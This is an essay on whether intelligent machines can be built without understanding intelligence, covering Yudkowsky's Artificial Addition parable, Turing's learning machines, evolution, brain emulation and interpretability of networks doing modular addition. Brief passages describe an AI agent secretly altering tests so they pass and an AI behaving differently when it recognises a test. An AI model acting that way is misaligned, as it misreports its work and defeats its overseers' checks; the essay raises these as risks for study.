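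Larson calls machine learning inductive because it works from large sets of data. That is a fair description of training, but the procedure that training produces isn't necessarily limited to induction, just as a child who learns to reason from examples can later reason about other things. Larson also argued that the designers of DeepMind's successful Go program made the important abductive inferences themselves and built the results into the system. People did choose the design and supply the rules of Go, but as with chess, knowing the rules is not enough to find good moves.

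### Artificial addition

Yudkowsky (2007) tells a parable in *Artificial Addition* about a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. They evolved the ability, and nobody has discovered the rules of arithmetic. Their pocket calculators contain a huge table of sums that experts have typed in, covering numbers from zero to one hundred. If somebody enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator displays an error. Philosophers argue over whether such machines really add or only simulate adding, and the best experts think it will take at least a century to build one that can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

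People in this world have plenty of suggestions for doing better:

- Store more facts, until real addition starts to appear.
- Have the machine learn how numbers are related by observing sets of apples, as children do.
- Teach it to understand language, so that it can pick up sums from the Web.
- Develop it as nature did, by evolution.
- Work from the bottom up, and let arithmetic emerge.
- Wait for computers as powerful as the human brain.
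- Scan a whole brain and simulate the circuits that do addition.
- Train neural networks, which can do things without anyone knowing how.

Others argue that machine intelligence can't be built at all, either because of Gödel's theorem or because the brain needs quantum physics to think.

They are missing the short procedure for addition, which is to add the digits in each column and carry when the total reaches ten. Anyone who knows it can write a program that adds numbers of any length. A table for all pairs of numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and one for numbers below a million needs a trillion, but the procedure stays the same size. Yudkowsky argues that every suggestion on the list avoids the real work of finding out what addition is. People who declare arithmetic forever mysterious and people who hope it will emerge make the same mistake of treating their own ignorance as a property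 of arithmetic.

He thought that AI had the same problem, and gave Judea Pearl's work on probability and networks of causes as an example of what a real insight can do. When a burglar alarm rings, a burglary becomes likely, but it becomes unlikely again if the owner hears that there was a small earthquake. Researchers invented dozens of special logics to allow for conclusions that people withdraw like this, and Pearl's work dealt with all such cases together. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that the alarm rings whenever either happens and never otherwise. After the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about one half. An earthquake would have set off the alarm anyway, so once the owner learns of one, the chance goes back to one in a thousand.

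### A small target and a blindfold

The parable rests on the argument that far more machine designs are possible than would work. If a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. Even if a trillion of them were intelligent, the chance of picking one at random would be less than one in a billion billion. Yudkowsky concludes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He compares someone who builds without understanding to a person shooting blindfolded at a distant target, who keeps insisting that nobody can prove the next shot will miss. Nobody can prove it, but the shot will almost certainly miss.

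This is a strong argument against guessing, but training a network isn't guessing. Imagine a lock with 100 switches that opens for only one combination. Somebody who flicks the switches at random will almost certainly never open it. If a light gets brighter whenever one more switch is in the right position, she can open it in a few minutes by trying each switch once. Training gives similar guidance. For every number inside the network, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the number in the direction that reduces the error.

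The lock is simpler than a network because its switches don't affect one another and its light is always a reliable guide. In a network, the effect of each number depends on the others, and low error on text doesn't guarantee intelligence. Reducing that error might have produced a system that was very good at predicting words and nothing else. Before anyone tried it on a large scale, it was reasonable to doubt that it would lead to anything interesting, but the blindfold comparison overstates this doubt by implying that failure was almost certain.

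One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the rules by which a neural network learns are far simpler than what it ends up learning. If so, the builders' task is much easier than the parable suggests, because they need only find a learning rule that works, and training will produce the rest. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that finding good learning rules also took insight, and the people who developed language models did understand a great deal about training. But they did not understand, or need to understand, the procedure that training would produce.

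Developments since 2007 count against the parable. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from text on the Web using enormous amounts of computing power, a combination of three suggestions mocked in the parable. They also had trouble with addition at first, as the machines in the parable did. Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems three years earlier could not reliably add two numbers, and writes that they are now resolving major open questions in mathematics on their own. Nobody gave them an explanation of mathematical thinking during those years. Researchers have worked out how some trained networks do addition, but only after the networks had learned to do it.

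### Growing what nobody understands

Yudkowsky's second reason for wanting to understand AI before building it has held up better than his first. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that our ignorance can't be what makes a network work, and that not knowing how your AI works is bad. The man said that intelligence was too hard to understand, so people would have to build it some other way. Yudkowsky answered that even if they succeeded, they would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome. A reader of *Artificial Addition* had already made a similar point using William Tell's shot at the apple on his son's head, where a near miss may be worse than not shooting.

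In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The second chapter, *Grown, Not Crafted*, is named for the difference between learned systems and hand-written software. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that recent progress in AI came from finding ways to grow AIs, not from a deeper understanding of intelligence, and that attempts to understand it had led to years of dead ends. This concedes the main point against the parable, since they now credit the field's success to a shortcut that the parable mocked.

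Yudkowsky and Soares think people could eventually understand intelligence. Scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could not explain life, and Lord Kelvin was still defending a "vital principle" in 1903. Intelligence also shows signs of having general principles. The same kind of brain that evolved when people were chipping stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, without needing a new part for each task. These are good reasons to expect a science of intelligence, but they don't imply that the science has to come before the machine. They compare current AI to alchemy, and alchemists made some things that worked.

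Their other example is Deep Blue, which its programmers wrote by hand, so an engineer can look at any piece of the code and see what it does and how it fits with the rest. The same engineer can know a language model's overall design completely and still have no idea what most of its internal numbers are for. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that there may be no short and complete description of how such a model works, since the same behaviour might come from machinery in a thousand different places. They say this makes trying to scale something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence an extremely bad idea, though it would not make intelligence itself incomprehensible.

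The small-target argument is much more convincing when applied to this danger. Suppose that developers train an AI agent to repair software and reward it whenever the tests pass. An agent that secretly alters the tests then earns the same reward as one that corrects the code, so a rising reward shows only that the agent is getting better at making tests pass. Developers who understood the agent's procedure could check which habit it had learned, instead of having to rely on watching what it does.

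People can build an intelligent system without understanding it, but they will then have much weaker grounds for trusting it. Experience can make up for some lack of understanding. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing how they worked, because they learned which doses were dangerous. But a capable AI system, unlike an anaesthetic, might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Doctors could also learn from a mistake that killed one patient, while the developers of a powerful enough AI system might not survive the first serious mistake. How likely these dangers are depends on what such systems would try to do, which nobody can currently work out from their internal numbers.

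Deutsch agrees with Yudkowsky that understanding should come first, but he is far less worried about what an AGI would do. He compares fears of rogue AGIs with the old fear that young people will reject their parents' values. An AGI would be a person, he argues, and people who grow up with full rights in an open society have no inherent tendency to violence. He thinks it would be wrong and dangerous to build one that could not disobey. His argument may hold for the kind of mind he describes, which learns by criticising its own ideas, including its moral ideas. But in Naval's interview he also says that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. That applies to his reassurances as well as to other people's fears, and it leaves open whether systems that people grow without such a theory would resemble the young people in his comparison.

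## The case that a system need not be understood to be built

Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* compares programming to planting a seed, which suggests that people might produce an intelligent machine before they have a theory of intelligence. But the comparison leaves out where the seed comes from. An acorn already contains most of what it needs to become an oak, so the planter doesn't have to understand how it grows. Someone who wants to grow a mind has to make the seed too, and if that means writing out in full how to think, she has saved herself no work. She needs a starting point much simpler than a mind, and a process that turns it into one. Turing had been looking for both since at least 1948.

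### Turing's trainable machines

In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing described what he called unorganised machines. According to *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996), he was probably the first person to consider building computers out of simple, neuron-like units connected largely at random.

Each unit is in one of two states, 0 or 1, and receives signals from two others. At every tick of a clock, it becomes 0 if both signals were 1, and otherwise it becomes 1. With the right wiring, a network of such units can carry out any logical operation, but random wiring is unlikely to do anything useful. Turing therefore added a switch to every connection, so that a trainer could turn connections on and off until the network did a particular job. He claimed that the right settings would turn a large enough network into a universal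 machine. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that this is false for the network as he defined it, though a second switch on each connection would fix this. A bigger problem was that Turing had no procedure for finding the settings, and a trainer who had to work out each one would just be programming the network in an awkward way.

Another of his machines did come with a procedure. In each of its states, this machine performs an action and then has two possible next states, but at first its instructions often don't specify which to take. Training fills these gaps:

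1. When the machine reaches a gap, it chooses a next state at random and records the choice as tentative.
2. If the trainer sends a pleasure signal, every tentative choice becomes permanent.
3. If she sends a pain signal, the machine erases every tentative choice.

Copeland and Proudfoot give an example with five states. The machine starts in state 2, performs action B and moves to state 4, where it performs action A. Its instructions don't cover what comes next, so it chooses at random between moving to state 3 and staying in state 4. The trainer can reward or punish the result without looking at the instructions. This training is crude because one pain signal wipes out good tentative choices along with bad ones. Still, Turing organised a machine of this kind, with a memory tape attached, into a universal machine on paper.

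Turing wanted to program a computer to simulate a learning machine and its teacher, leave it running, and then check on its progress like an "inspector of schools". He never got far with this. Farley and Clark, two researchers at MIT, ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died.

In his 1950 paper, Turing estimated that sixty people might program an adult mind in fifty years if each wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, as he did, and never had to throw any away. He preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of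 a change that will fix it.

Turing defined reward and punishment without assuming that the machine feels anything. A punishment makes whatever came just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward makes whatever came just before it more likely. He also saw that a teacher can convey little this way. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The teacher would need another channel, such as a simple language for giving orders.

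Turing thought a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer instead tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. A learning machine may seem paradoxical, because its rules are supposed to fix how it will react whatever happens to it. Turing answered that the rules that change during learning are less fundamental than those that stay the same, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

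The plan saves work only if a child's mind is much simpler than an adult's. Turing hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He gave no evidence for this, and he admitted that his one experiment in teaching a child machine had not really succeeded. If babies are born with much more mechanism than he hoped, somebody would have to program all of it or find another way to produce it.

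### Evolution as a precedent

Babies have their mechanism because of evolution, a process that involves no understanding at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases an argument on this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people will be able to produce human-level AI within centuries.
3. So they will produce it, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

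He reasons that people have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did. An opponent could reply that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck.

A defender of the third premise can also object, correctly, that nobody built human beings, so they are not an example of people building what they don't understand. But the premise then loses most of its appeal, which comes from the fact that it seems only someone who understood intelligence could put an intelligent thing together. Evolution did so without anyone who understood intelligence.

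In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, complained that, under Darwin's theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie thought this was absurd, but Dennett quotes it as an accurate statement of what Darwin discovered. He calls the general idea "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one. Dennett thinks Turing discovered something similar about calculation, that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

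Dennett also argues that comprehension itself consists of many smaller competences, none of which involves comprehension. This is much more controversial, but the case against the third premise requires only that a process without understanding can produce something intelligent, which biology supports.

A more serious worry is that evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Anyone who wonders which is true lives on a planet where such intelligence evolved, however improbable that was, so an observer's existence seems to fit both possibilities equally well.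 If the second is right, engineers can't expect to repeat what evolution did just by setting up a similar process.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence favours the smooth path. According to the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The smooth path would lead to about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so our existence would make it more likely by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no biological evidence. The alternative, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason only as if we had been picked at random from all observers. Our existence is then not evidence either way, since all evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved.

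Intelligence outside our own line of ancestry is better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because nothing guarantees that observers will find it there. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses now have good memories and use tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So getting from a primitive nervous system to fairly sophisticated behaviour probably didn't take extraordinary luck. It may have taken such luck to evolve nervous systems at all, since that happened only once, and to get from sophisticated behaviour to human ability.

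The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Evolution on Earth took about 4.5 billion of the 5.6 billion years that may be available. So among planets where all n steps happen in time, the fraction that finish at least as early as Earth did is about:

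(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

If the evolution of human intelligence required n hard steps, the chance that all of them would be finished this early in Earth's habitable period is roughly a fifth if n is 7, but less than one in a billion if n is 100. There were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so a single step could still have been almost impossible.

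*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes a model in which intelligent life evolved without any hard steps. Its lead author, Dan Mills, says in Smithsonian magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* that the transitions leading to humans may not have been unlikely in the time available. If he is right, the objection from luck is much weaker. Shulman and Bostrom, who don't rely on his model, conclude that the objection weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't cripple it.

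Repeating evolution on a computer would be another matter. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of activity. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need to perform

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second,

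while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶. Their full range, which allows for simpler and more detailed models, runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Engineers could save a great deal by selecting only for intelligence, whereas natural selection also acted on such things as resistance to parasites, but nobody knows how much they would save. Evolution is good evidence that intelligence can arise without being understood, but copying its method step by step would be a terrible way to build a machine.

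### Copying a brain

Chalmers also argues that people could build an intelligent machine by copying the brain rather than repeating evolution. He reasons that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The result would be intelligent, at least if we judge intelligence by behaviour. He adds that Penrose's argument doesn't rule out an intelligent machine, because if the brain relies on physics that no computer can imitate, people might build a device that relies on the same physics.

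Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the practical steps in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan them. Software would then trace the neurons and their connections through the images and build a working model, which would run on a computer along with a simulated body. The builders would need to know which details of the brain matter, what the parts do and how neighbouring parts affect one another, but not how the brain as a whole thinks.

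Nobody is sure which details of a brain a simulation must copy. The simplest model of a human brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons, would need around 10¹⁴ operations per second. A realistic model of each neuron's electrical behaviour would need about 10¹⁷, which is within the range of today's largest supercomputers. If the chemistry inside each connection also matters, the simulation would need far more computation and the brain scans would have to capture far more detail.

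Turing gave a reason to doubt that anyone could learn enough about a brain to model it mathematically, a doubt now called Turing's Wager. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number, and he thought even a thousand years would not be enough. Trying every number would take about 600 million years. A brain is far more complicated than this program, so working out a mathematical model of one may be hopeless in practice.

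Turing used the example to support the point he had made to Polanyi in Manchester, that rules may exist even if nobody has found them. It is a weaker objection to emulation than it looks, because he challenged people to work out the program from its answers alone. An engineer who could read the computer's storage could have copied the program without understanding it. Brain scanning is an attempt to read the brain's storage in the same way, and the question is whether scans show what is stored there.

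Simulating a fruit fly is the best test so far of whether a system can be built without being understood. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulation of these neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. Each simulated neuron follows a simple rule. It adds up incoming signals, gradually loses some of the total, and fires when the total gets high enough. The connections between neurons never change, so the simulated fly can't form memories.

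*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a news report from *China Science Daily*, explains that a wiring map shows how a nervous system is organised but not how it works. It describes a newer model, presented in November 2026, in which researchers linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract and used machine learning to help work out what the map leaves open. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of steering neurons became active in much the same pattern as in a living fly. Activating those neurons also made the simulated fly turn. This is better evidence than lifelike walking because it compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal.

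Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that lifelike walking proves little. They connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, makes a similar complaint about the videos that followed the release of a male fly's wiring in September 2026. The creator of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said the system was overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others.

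Nobody has yet copied even a fly completely, and some results that look like successful copying were really achieved by training. This weakens the case for emulation, but it doesn't support the third premise, since nobody needed to understand the trained network either.

### Skills that people cannot explain

Michael Polanyi, who told Turing in 1949 that nobody can specify a mind, later explained why even ordinary skills are so hard to specify. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He used the term "tacit knowledge" for what we know but can't tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the curve's sharpness should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't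 help them balance.

The economist David Autor used this idea in a 2014 paper to explain which jobs computers had taken over. If programmers have to write down every step, they can automate bookkeeping, but not cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as they do for robots in factories, or they can have a machine learn from examples. He was unsure how far learning would go. For example, a system trained only on pictures of chairs may miss that a chair is something to sit on.

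Tacit knowledge strongly supports the second premise, since a programmer can't write down rules that nobody can state. But it also shows why the third premise fails. Someone can label a thousand photographs of faces without being able to explain how she recognises them, or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to explain what makes it persuasive. These examples contain information about her skills that she can't put into words. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, and nobody had to solve Polanyi's paradox by finding the rules first.

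Polanyi might have answered that these skills don't follow rules at all, in which case no program could have them. Turing had already dealt with a similar argument by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is something a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. Turing agreed that nobody could write enough of these rules to cover every situation, including a faulty light that shows red and green together. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People can lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour, as the cyclist does. A machine that learns to ride a bicycle needs a procedure that works, whether or not anyone could use it as advice.

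Learning from examples can go wrong because several patterns may fit the same examples. If every photograph of a chair was taken indoors, a system might learn to recognise rooms instead of chairs. Learning from examples also requires people who already have the skill. To surpass them, a machine needs some other guide, such as a reward for solving problems.

### What the builders have to understand

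The word "understand" can apply to three different things here. A builder may understand the measure of success, meaning what counts as doing better. She may understand the process that improves the system. Or she may understand the resulting mechanism, meaning how the finished system does what it does. The routes differ in which of these they require:

| Route | Measure of success | Improving process | Resulting mechanism |
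|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit design | Required | None, apart from the programmers' own revisions | Required |
| Natural selection | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Artificial evolution | Required | Required | Not required |
| Brain emulation | Required, to check the copy | None, but scanning and simulation must be accurate | Required for the parts only |
| Learning from examples or rewards | Required | Required | Not required |

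Even where the table has "required", working knowledge may be enough. Turing's experimenter could judge which child machine learned better without defining intelligence. People who train neural networks often find by experiment that a change helps and explain why later, if at all. But they do need a process that makes use of partial success, so Yudkowsky's comparison with a blindfolded archer doesn't fit them.

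A defender of the argument might say that these builders do know how to program intelligence, because they know how to program the process that leads to it. But if writing a training program counts as knowing how to program whatever it produces, people may already know how to program insight or creativity without being able to describe either, which would make the second premise false. Otherwise, people can build things they don't know how to program, and the third premise is false. The argument needs both premises, so its defender has to show that no such process could produce the missing capacity, and not knowing how the capacity works is not a reason to think so.

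### How long a route may be

Any of these routes may still be long. Evolution took about four billion years. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) reports that the map of the male fly's 166,700 neurons took ten years, including 44 person-years of checking by hand. At the same rate, checking a mouse's 70 million neurons would take more than 18,000 person-years, and checking a human brain would take over 20 million. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the results another $7–21 billion. Better software could greatly reduce the checking needed. Progress may also be slow partly because few people work on emulation directly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), estimate that fewer than 500 do.

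Learning turned out to be the quickest route, but nobody could have worked out how long it would take just from knowing that the route existed. In 1951 Turing thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Machines that could converse fluently on almost any subject arrived about seventy years after Turing's talk but only about a dozen years after Chalmers's paper, though the argument from evolution was equally good at both times.

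## What a trained network learns that nobody wrote

Training a neural network produces a working procedure, but usually nobody knows what it is. Researchers have recovered the procedure in a few cases, mostly for arithmetic. In those cases we can compare what the builders supplied with what training produced, and check whether the builders put the procedure there indirectly.

### How training works

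A neural network is a long calculation. It turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them to get a new list, and repeats this through one or more layers. Each number in a new list is the output of one artificial neuron. The network's parameters are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training changes them.

Training needs a measure of error, L, which is large when the output is bad. The usual way to reduce it is gradient descent. For each parameter w, the training program calculates ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error rises as w increases. It then applies the rule

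new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that people choose. The minus sign moves w in whichever direction reduces the error.

A very small network might have one parameter, w, and multiply its input by w. If the input is 2, the desired output is 6, and w starts at 1, the output is 2. The error is the square of the difference, L = (2w − 6)², which starts at 16. Its derivative, ∂L/∂w = 4(2w − 6), is −16 when w is 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Nobody told the program to multiply by 3. Anyone could have worked that out by hand here, but the same rule can adjust billions of parameters at once, in networks where nobody could.

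A language model learns by the same rule, with the error −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The network gives every word (or piece of a word) a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two words are plausible and their scores are equal, so each has a probability of one half and the error is 1. If a training step raises the correct word's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, the correct word's probability rises to about 0.73 and the error falls to about 0.45. The program can change the scores only by changing parameters, and the same parameters help to predict many other words in other texts, so training favours changes that help with many texts at once. To write, a trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and starts again.

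People choose a network's architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), the data, the error measure and the optimiser, which is the exact version of gradient descent. They don't choose the final parameters. Nobody decides what a particular neuron should respond to, how the model should represent a number or a city, or what steps should lead from a question to an answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the AI company Anthropic writes that the strategies its model Claude learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

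### A network that learned to add

Interpretability research tries to find out what procedure a trained system is using. One of its most complete results concerns a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. A total of 113 or more wraps around, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

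The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it had only one layer and a little over 200,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon got every training pair right and almost every other pair wrong, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

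Nanda and colleagues then examined the parameters to find out how the trained network adds. Its method is roughly this:

1. Turn each number into an angle by multiplying it by k × 360°/113, where k is a whole number, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the two angles, A and B, using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching identity for sines.
3. For each possible answer, with angle C, calculate cos(A + B − C). This is 1 if C is the same angle as A + B, and less than 1 otherwise.
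4. Do this for five values of k, add up the results, and give the answer with the highest total.

The five values in the main network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 100 + 50 with k = 14, where each unit is worth about 44.6°. The number 100 becomes 4,460.2°, which is 140.2° after twelve full turns, and 50 becomes 70.1° after six. The identity gives

cos(A + B) ≈ (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) ≈ −0.86,

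which is the cosine of 210.3°, the sum of the two angles. The answer 37 becomes 1,650.3°, and after four full turns this is also 210.3°. So 37 scores 1.

One value of k is not enough. Eight steps of 44.6° make almost exactly a full turn, so 45, which is 8 too high, scores nearly as well as 37. The other values of k rule it out:

| k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
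| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The table counts all five values equally, while the real network gives some of them more weight than others.

A mathematical description can fit a network's behaviour without capturing how the network works, so the researchers tested theirs in several ways. Activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased, which would be unlikely if the network used another method. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula using a single value of k predicted most of the activity. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing the part of the output associated with any one of the five values of k made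 the network much worse. Keeping only those five parts reduced the error by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

They also tracked when the method developed by testing the network at different points in training, both with only the five values of k and without them. The trigonometric method grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. The cause was weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the parameters unless they need to stay large to keep the error low. Memorising thousands of sums takes larger parameters than the trigonometric method does. Without weight decay or something similar, the jump never happened.

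The researchers therefore did make training favour economical solutions, but they hadn't told the network to use trigonometry. They had to work hard to discover that it did. At first the network was much like the calculators in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition*, which looked up sums in a table. Training then produced a method that also worked for the 70% of sums missing from its table.

This network is a clear counterexample to two suspicions that a defender of the third premise might have: that a trained network never has a procedure, only a large store of examples, and that its builders always supply the procedure without noticing. It does not refute the premise by itself, because any programmer can write addition modulo 113 in one line of code.

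### Clocks and pizzas

Networks of the same kind trained on the same task don't always learn the same procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which they found in similar networks that added modulo 59. The Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but it averages the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles.

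On a clock face, for example, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4, since 12 counts as 0 on a clock. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8, and 7 + 9 is also 4 on a clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by cutting the circle into slices and checking which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in.

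This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pair 1 and 7 has a different sum from the pair 2 and 8, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the slices meet. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The trained network compensated by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. It got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

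Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on details such as its width and how much it could use attention, the part of a transformer that lets information from one position affect another. The Clock requires multiplying two inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. Some networks used several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and others used methods that didn't involve circles. So designers influence which procedure a network learns, but they may not know this, or know that more than one was possible.

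*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more general method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and only the correct answer is consistent with every frequency.

Modular multiplication was harder to decode. Researchers looked for the same waves as in addition and found a mixture of nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were using the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Since 3⁶ is 1, 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the same as 4 × 5 modulo 7. Listing the numbers by exponent instead of by size reveals waves as simple as those for addition.

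### Addition in language models

Large language models are a better test of the third premise, because nobody knows how to write a program by hand that converses as they do. Most of them also learned to add without anyone training them specifically for addition, because being able to add makes some of the text they learn from easier to predict.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three medium-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

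All three models represent a number by its position on several circles and a line, which together form a kind of spiral. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 records the last digit, and the circle of 2 records whether the number is odd or even. The numbers 30 and 130 are in the same place on the circle of 100, but the line can separate them. To add two numbers, the models seem to combine their spirals into a spiral for the sum, as in the Clock.

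To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, then replaced part of its internal activity with what their spiral formula predicted for another sum. This moved the model's answer towards the second sum almost as strongly as copying in the real activity from that sum did. When they deleted the spiral from GPT-J, its performance fell about as much as when they deleted its whole representation of the number.

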